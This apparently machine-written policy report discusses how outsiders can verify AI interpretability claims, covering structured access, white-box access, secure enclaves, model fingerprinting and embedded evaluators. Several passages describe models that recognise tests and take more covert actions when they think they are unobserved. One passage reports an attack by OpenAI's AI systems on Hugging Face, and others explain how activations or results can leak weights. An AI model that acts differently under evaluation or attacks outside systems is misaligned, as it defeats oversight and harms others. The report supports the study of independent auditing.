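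Clinical trial data are a fixed record, so once YODA had Medtronic's data, later researchers could request the same dataset that York and Oregon had used. To allow similar checks, an AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, along with the tools and prompts from the original study, until the outsiders had finished and other people had been given time to question their work.

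## How much access does each kind of check need?

Outsiders can use a preserved model only if they have access to it, and the least access a developer can offer them depends on the check. Repeating a concept injection requires altering the model's activations but may not require reading any, whereas retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires reading an enormous number of them.

### Structured access

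In 2022 Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, used the term "structured access" for an option between publishing a model's weights and giving outsiders no access. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface, under rules meant to prevent misuse and copying. An ordinary commercial API is a simple example.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what an interface to a proprietary model would have to offer safety researchers. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling the model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining background material such as training data or earlier checkpoints. They then examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models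 that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models, and two used a mixture.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever be enough for interpretability. One thought "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Another suggested that researchers could map some of a model's structure without learning the actual numbers, and another replied that even this would reveal a lot about the architecture. Bucknall and Trager's own classification partly supports the second view, because it treats inspecting a model and modifying it as separate. A researcher can switch off part of a model and watch what changes without knowing the original values, or train a probe without viewing the activations it learns from.

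One proposed "research API" would offer fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next tokens, families of related models, and continued access to older versions. It would also give trusted researchers more information about each model. Without such information, one researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the company had not trained it that way.

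The research API excluded activations and weights because Bucknall and Trager considered them too sensitive to include while the methods that use them were so immature. That was reasonable in 2023, when one of their interviewees was fairly sure that no interpretability method could support a confident safety claim. That exclusion is much harder to defend now that developers make such claims and use activation probes to monitor their models.

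### The case for white-box access

Researchers usually divide access into three grades. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access allows full use of weights, activations and gradients. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only outputs can test only a tiny share of possible inputs and may misidentify why the model responded as it did.

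Models that recognise tests make this problem worse. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't allow even these edits, which changed only the model's written reasoning.

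A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Using internal tools, Anthropic estimated the rate of unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for expressed awareness. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect test awareness. It also wants them to be able to steer a model away from thinking it is in a test, if the developer does this internally.

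Apollo's third demand is parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This is the best of the three rules for confirming findings, because it bases outsiders' access on the methods behind the company's claim. For example, a company that cites a steering experiment as safety evidence would struggle to argue that steering is too immature for outsiders to use.

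Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so deeper access would help its own work. Its argument is also slightly circular, because the 6.5% figure is itself an internal finding that no outsider has confirmed. But if the figure is wrong, that is another reason to let outsiders check it.

### Three levels, and three things to ask for

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes the model access of the one before.

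| Level | Model access | Information (examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics excluded from the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method | Detailed methods of the company's own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
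| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The scheme is designed for tests of dangerous capabilities and fits interpretability rather badly. Outsiders get no activations until AL3, the most demanding level, so nearly every check of an interpretability finding falls there, including checks that need only one number from inside the model. Yet the same paper classes viewing some activations as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues probably left activations out of AL2 because they based that level on what companies had already given to evaluators. In January 2026, they believed that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

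Separating the three aspects of access is more useful than the levels themselves, because one aspect can't simply replace another. For example, perfect access to Opus 4.6's activations would not have been enough to explain its Russian replies without the training data.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A well-prepared team might repeat a concept injection experiment in that time, but it probably couldn't also retrain the tools, investigate a disagreement and rerun the experiment.

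### What the EU means by "appropriate"

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models should meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. They must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The Code doesn't list what each of these includes, except that 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations.

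Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. Under their interpretation, access to activations goes beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research points out that an appendix to the Code already lists activations and gradients among what a company's in-house evaluators should have, where appropriate. If that is adequate access for in-house evaluators, it is odd to consider it unusual for external ones. Apollo suggests that official guidelines could settle the question.

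Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This doesn't entitle university laboratories to test the models. The Code's provisions on evaluators also concern systemic risks, such as losing control of a model. They might cover a claim that Claude behaved well without recognising a test, if the company relied on that claim to assess such a risk, but presumably not a claim that Claude plans its rhymes.

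### What deeper access could leak

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of different types of access as low, medium or high. It comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. The paper finds some risk in every type of access, since even someone with black-box access can use a model's answers to train an imitation. It rates read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and write access as a high risk for tampering, bypassing safety controls and harmful use.

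One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. But Meta had handed out copies, which is riskier than letting outsiders run experiments on Meta's own machines.

The ratings are too coarse to make that distinction. Hurel and colleagues put reading activations in the same category as reading weights, and changing activations in the same category as permanently changing weights. A concept injection lasts only for the run and leaves the model itself unaltered, but a developer who looked only at the ratings might still refuse it. That would go against the taskforce's advice to match protections to specific risks instead of imposing blanket restrictions. Its suggested protections include logging every session, vetting evaluators, making accounts expire automatically and using environments that prevent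 data export.

Activations are sensitive for a good reason, though. Bucknall and Trager warn that somebody with comprehensive access to them can work out the weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. Much of a language model consists of multiplying a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get another vector $y$. Suppose that $x$ has $d$ numbers and that an outsider records $x$ and $y$ for $d$ tokens. Placing the recorded vectors side by side as the columns of $X$ and $Y$ gives

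$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

as long as none of the recorded inputs is a combination of the others. If $d$ is 10,000, a text of about 7,500 words could be enough to recover that matrix. Rounding errors make this harder in practice, and so does seeing only the output of a whole layer, which involves several matrices and other operations in between.

Token probabilities can also reveal $d$, the length of a model's final vector. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to score all the possible next tokens, so at most $d$ of the resulting lists of scores can be linearly independent. Anyone who collects enough complete lists can count the independent ones and learn $d$. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of leak as a risk of grey-box access.

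The same algebra suggests limiting exports as a defence. $Y$ contains exactly as many numbers as $W$, so the outsider has to export at least as much data as the matrix holds, and the same is true of the whole model. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a team that may export only one gigabyte can leave with at most a thousandth of it. A strict limit would make outright theft through the interface nearly impossible, though it would not hide the architecture or prevent imitation.

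### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers already run experiments this way on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, software for writing experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded computing service that runs those experiments on large models.

The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer. NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a set of operations with marked connections to the model's computation. A "getter" copies a value from the model into the experiment, and a "setter" puts a value from the experiment back into the model. The researcher sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out its operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

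In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the". The graph sets the values of three neurons in layer 16 to 10 and saves the final scores, and the model's next word becomes "lie". The researcher does this without downloading any of the model's weights or looking at any other neuron.

The graph must follow the order of the computation. An experiment can read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same pass. More precisely, no path through the model may lead from a point that a setter changes to a point that a getter reads.

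The graph can also include the analysis, so much less data has to leave the server. In activation patching, which swaps in activations from another prompt, researchers often measure how much the model's preference between two answers changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues computed this on the server and returned only the result. For a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per token at each layer would produce a billion activations, but the researcher needs only one number.

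NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list, mainly to stop users from interfering with each other's experiments, since many people share one copy of a model. Users can still save large quantities of activations, which is harmless when the model is public. A company with a proprietary model would need to add limits on exporting them.

It might also prefer the software's original design, a fixed graph of approved operations, because that is easier to inspect for attempted theft. The current version, described in NDIF's *nnsight*, is more flexible. It captures the researcher's own code and runs it alongside the model, pausing whenever the code needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet.

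None of this gives anyone access to Claude, since all the models available have public weights. In April 2026 they included Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF also hosted smaller Llama 3.1 models and some DeepSeek-R1 models. The computing is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart.

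Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same approach while keeping their weights secret, and invite them to do so. The engineering is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2021, Anthropic described Garcon, its internal system for remote experiments. It lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. That is acceptable for a company's own staff, but a service for outsiders would have to be more restrictive.

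### The least access for each check

The usual grades of access combine what an outsider can do inside the model with what they can take away, so the table separates the two. "Sourced" means researchers have stated the access requirement, and "inferred" means it follows from how the experiment works. Everything in the last two columns is inferred.

| Check | Least access | Basis for the access | What has to leave the server | What this could reveal |
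|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a behavioural prediction | Sampling from a fixed version of the model | Sourced: Bucknall and Trager | Text | Material for training an imitation |
| Repeating a concept injection | Adding a vector at a chosen layer while the model writes | Inferred | Text | The number of layers; possibly ways around safety training |
| Checking a feature label | Running new texts through the model and its SAE | Inferred | One number per token | Very little about the model |
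| Retraining an SAE | Activations from one layer for a huge amount of text | Inferred | Test scores, if the training happens on the server | Little, unless the finished SAE leaves too |
| Retraining a natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Training two altered copies of the model | Inferred | Explanations and reconstruction scores | Whatever the explanations disclose; nearly the whole model if a copy leaves |
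| Tracing a circuit | Reading and changing activations at many layers, usually with gradients | Sourced: Bucknall and Trager | A list of connections and their effects | Much of the architecture |

A behavioural prediction is easy to test only if the tester has access to the model version it concerns. The public API is enough only for claims about released models.

Outsiders can run a concept injection without seeing the vector. They choose the prompts from which the server computes it, set the layer and strength, and receive the model's full answers. If they can also control which tokens receive the injection, they could run the stricter tests that researchers have tried on open models, such as switching the injection off before the model answers.

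The developer is right to worry about misuse. Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction for research, but someone else could do the same to get dangerous help. Restricting the service to harmless prompts would remove most of this risk and barely limit the introspection experiment.

Checking a feature's label requires even less access. Outsiders can match shuffled labels to features without any access to the model if the developer supplies the texts, but then the developer has chosen the evidence. Outsiders should be able to submit their own texts, including ones that almost fit the label. For a feature labeled "deception", one could be a magician's instructions for a trick. The server would return only how strongly the feature responded to each token. To test whether the feature affects the model's behavior, outsiders would also need to change the feature's strength.

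Retraining an SAE is different because it needs so much data. The activations from a single layer take up 20 terabytes for a billion tokens, at 10,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number. That is 20 times the size of the trillion-weight model above. Developers should not export that much data, and outsiders do not need it, because they can send their training code to run where the data is stored, choose new random seeds, and take away the percentage of features that reappear.

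An NLA is harder still to check, since both of its halves start as copies of the model under study. Retraining one takes a lot of computing power and requires fine-tuning towards a custom objective, which puts it firmly in AL3. The developer could instead let outsiders submit their own texts to its existing NLA. This would take less computing power, but any fault in the NLA's training would affect the outsiders' results too.

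In circuit tracing, testing a developer's explanation takes much less access than finding a rival one. Once a developer has published a claim that particular features cause a particular answer, outsiders can test it by changing those features and measuring the effect. To find a rival explanation, they have to explore layers and features that the developer never mentioned. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving researchers only the minimum access that a project requires. The rule is sensible for security, but if the developer's explanation defines the project, it could limit outsiders to testing that explanation. Any serious confirmation should therefore include at least one team with permission to explore other parts of the model.

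Outsiders who work through an interface have to trust that the server ran the model and code they asked for, however much access they have. An evaluator inside the company might observe the run, and a secure enclave could in principle prove what ran.

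## Can a check run without either side revealing its secrets?

Outsiders who work through a developer's interface have to trust the server and reveal their tests to the developer. A secure enclave, hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator, could in principle solve both problems. Researchers have used enclaves to test a closed model's answers and to read an open model's activations, but apparently not yet to check a claim about a closed model's internals.

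### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the underlying conflict the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same things with the roles reversed. The problem arises when both pairs overlap:

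$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

Evaluators want activations and training details that developers prefer to hide. Less obviously, developers want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluators work, which reveals their tests.

Evaluators hide their tests mainly because a question that leaks into the training data no longer measures much. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, because the test's makers did not want to send the fully private questions through a company's API. A developer could also tailor a model to a test it knew about. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and their emission controls worked properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues point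 out that an AI developer wouldn't even need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Leaks into the training data matter less for interpretability, because the model is already trained when anyone checks a finding about it. But outsiders still need to keep some things secret, such as which injections are shams or which texts almost fit a feature's label. A developer that saw these in advance could pick the layer or sparse autoencoder (SAE) that handled them best.

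One argument against secrecy is that it limits how much a developer can help an evaluator. After METR (then part of ARC) tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped more if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help as extra access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. That seems right for a confirmation, because a developer that helps to design the check may pass on any mistaken assumptions from the original study.

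A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets, but the developer would have to give up some control to it. Multi-party computation is a cryptographic technique that lets two parties compute a joint result without showing their inputs to anyone. In practice the extra computation can be prohibitive, according to *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. An enclave runs much faster, but both parties have to trust the hardware.

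### How an enclave works

Enclaves rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* how an enclave can protect a model and a set of tests from each other's owners:

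1. **Root of trust:** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. **Start-up:** The chip creates a fresh key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. **Measurement:** Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, computes the hash of the next layer before starting it.
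4. **Attestation:** The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a random number from the user, and a public key that the enclave has just made. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. **Verification:** Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects, which it can work out by building the software from public source code. If they match, it encrypts its files so that only this enclave can read them.
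6. **Loading and approval:** The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the tests and the analysis code. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
7. **Release:** The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on. Then it shuts down.

The sixth step creates a problem because the code may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues would let each party black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. NDIF has a similar list for experiments on open models, but this one protects both parties.

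The scheme assumes that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer will not collude. An enclave can also leak information without anyone breaking its encryption. On Intel TDX, a widely used enclave technology, a hostile operator can infer prompts by watching which parts of memory the software reads as it splits text into tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. It said it was unclear how well they would resist attack and suggested that they might need new chips.

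### Three trials on models' outputs

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Neither partner risked a real secret, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that time. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which few developers would accept for a model they cared about.

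*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that depended less on goodwill. The team ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and had to compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit the model into memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the original. The loss of accuracy matters for interpretability because activations from a compressed copy may differ from those in the original study.

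In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had run the first trial with real secrets on both sides. "Double-blind" here means that each side hides its property from the other, not that anyone hides the answer to prevent bias. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that ran on a single GPU, with prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve held by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the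 weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini. They acknowledge three gaps in the trial. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can't rebuild Google's enclave operating system exactly, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

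The last and most awkward gap is that Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, yet AVERI relied partly on Google for proof that Google could not read its prompts. There is no sign that Google did anything wrong, but using another company's cloud, or having a second organisation verify the attestation, would make the guarantee much stronger.

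All three trials tested only what the models wrote. They could have confirmed that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not that it recognised a test or noticed an injected concept. The enclave has to give outsiders some access to activations before they can confirm either of those.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a design for such a check. It adds a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" to an ordinary enclave, which gives evaluators signals from inside the model but not its raw weights. It also adds a controlled exit for results, which limits how much of the model anyone could extract. The design has three versions, which differ in whom each party has to trust. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but somebody still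 has to build and test the interface.

A standard interface would also save a lot of time, because a developer could approve a set of commands once and then let the team combine them freely. If a team looking for a rival explanation ran 100 small experiments, each depending on the one before, and each needed a 28-minute approval like the one in OpenMined's first trial, the approvals alone would take about 47 hours.

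Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a simpler arrangement, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in the result. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that turning on the enclave's protection made the work 33 to 38% slower.

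The table gives the times behind this estimate. These times seem to come from a run on a different model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate percentages for GLM-5.1.

| How the model ran | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One instruction at a time, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
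| One instruction at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the slowdown comes from how vllm-lens runs the model. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies the activations with small pieces of Python code, which a replay would skip. The tool therefore turns recording off, and the processor sends every instruction separately.

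The enclave encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, so each separate instruction adds a small delay. Even without vllm-lens installed, protection added 0.05 seconds in the normal mode and 0.53 seconds without the recording. With vllm-lens, it added 0.60 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers that researchers want to read, which should remove much of the delay.

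The range of 33 to 38% also leaves out a larger slowdown, because it compares the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one. The last row is almost five times slower than normal running with no protection, mostly because of the execution mode. This hardly matters for a few thousand concept injections, but it would add a lot of computing time to retraining an SAE on a billion tokens.

Faster chips may increase the relative slowdown from encryption, because the GPU computes faster but the encrypted traffic does not speed up to match. NVIDIA explains that encryption slows small units of work the most. Phala, another company that works on enclaves, measured performance losses of 13 to 22% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and up to 25% for models such as GLM-5.1 that use only some of their weights for each token.

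Even so, Pour Demain's result is encouraging. The Cambridge team had struggled to fit a model with eight billion weights into an enclave, and Pour Demain used one almost a hundred times larger. However, the weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so no developer had to decide whether the protection was good enough. Models with trillions of weights may also need enclaves that span many machines, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

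Developers know about secure enclaves. Anthropic has published design principles for running models in them, including how to load a model securely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

### Is it the same model?

Attestation shows which software an enclave ran, but not whether the model inside is the one in the paper or the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for evaluation and release another, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the most profitable.

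A published fingerprint of the weights would make such a swap much harder. The developer would publish the hash $H(W)$ of the weights $W$ along with its paper, which reveals nothing useful about the weights themselves. The enclave would compute the hash of whatever model the developer loaded and include it in the attestation. Outsiders could then check that

$$H(W_{\text{paper}}) = H(W_{\text{check}}) = H(W_{\text{deployed}})$$

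Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to show that the model customers use is the one that was tested. Their enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the tests and the result, and publishes it in a public log. Customers then use the model through another enclave, which hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if they don't match the log. The developer would therefore have to serve customers from enclaves too, which would make the model somewhat slower.

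Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model, which has a different hash from the original. In the Cambridge design, an enclave does the compression and signs a statement linking the two hashes. This proves that one file came from the other, but compression might weaken a feature or the model's ability to detect injections. Outsiders should therefore repeat at least part of the check on the copy that customers use. Hidden instructions and sampling settings can also change what a model does without changing its weights, so the attestation should cover them.

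The first equality is harder to establish, because the original researchers presumably worked on ordinary machines. A dated fingerprint proves that a file existed by a certain day, not that the researchers used it. An honest team could easily publish the wrong fingerprint, particularly if it studied one of several early training versions, like the versions of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian.

A rerun is a weak check for most purposes, but it can help show that outsiders have the right model. They probably do if the original code gives the published results on the fingerprinted weights. The results need to be detailed, because many models might detect 20% of injections, but hardly any other model would produce nearly the same activations on ten specified prompts. Developers should therefore keep a few such activations from the original study, which the enclave could compare with those from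 the rerun without releasing them.

As an easier first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the developer give every version an arbitrary identifier. This commits the developer to a statement that somebody could later show to be false, though an identifier proves nothing by itself.

Fingerprints can't confirm that code outsiders aren't able to read works correctly. If a hidden part of the developer's software returned activations from the wrong layer, the attestation would still show only that this software had run. Outsiders can catch some of these faults by injecting a known vector at one layer and then reading the same layer. The activations should have changed by exactly the injected amount, apart from rounding. This test would expose an honest mistake, but a developer determined to cheat could still pass it.

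### What the results give away

An enclave protects only what stays inside it, not the results the parties agree to release. The developer's main worry is that an evaluator's code could hide pieces of the weights in an innocent-looking result, for example in the last few digits of a success rate.

Rounding the results prevents most of this leakage. A success rate rounded to a tenth of a percentage point can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 1001 \approx 10$ bits of information. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through rounded success rates would take 800 billion results. Raw activations can reveal far more. The activations for one token at one layer, at 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, carry up to 160,000 bits, as many as 16,000 rounded success rates.

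Details of the architecture can still leak, since seven bits can encode the number of layers in any model with up to 128. To guard against similar leaks through token probabilities, Bucknall and colleagues suggest legal agreements, and perhaps software that detects the systematic queries an extraction attack requires. The same safeguards seem reasonable for activations, as long as the evaluators are identifiable organisations with something to lose.

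Text is harder to control than numbers, which can be rounded to reveal less. An explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) might disclose something about the training data, so a developer would want to read it before release. But the explanation also describes the evaluator's prompt, so this review would reveal information about the prompt to the developer. A neutral reviewer could read the explanation instead, or a language model inside the enclave could, along the lines proposed in *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. If the developer supplied that language model, the evaluator would also have to trust it.

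Activations can also reveal the evaluator's tests. The developer has the model, so it could use an NLA to get a rough description of the text that produced any activation it received, or run likely prompts until one produced the same activation. The enclave should therefore send activations only to the evaluator, who can share averages over many prompts with the developer until the check is complete.

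## How independent are evaluators who work inside the developer?

A secure enclave is meant to let outsiders check a model without either side revealing its secrets. Developers have recently tried letting a few outsiders in instead. These embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices or on its systems and can see far more than they could through any interface. But the developer usually decides who comes in, what they can look at and which details they can publish.

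In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some interpretability findings, such as the one about Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, also concern early training versions.

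### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It began with six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and gave them company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

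METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. On the main benchmark index, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

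METR's reanalysis gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

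Readers can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything of interest inside an AI company, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was removed, but have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

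Anthropic also controlled part of the agenda. Midway through the study, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached any conclusion.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced four arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's terms with those the assessors published.

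| Assessor | Arrangement | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert training or control, and whether anyone could detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |
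| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the company's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research describes its four areas of study in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

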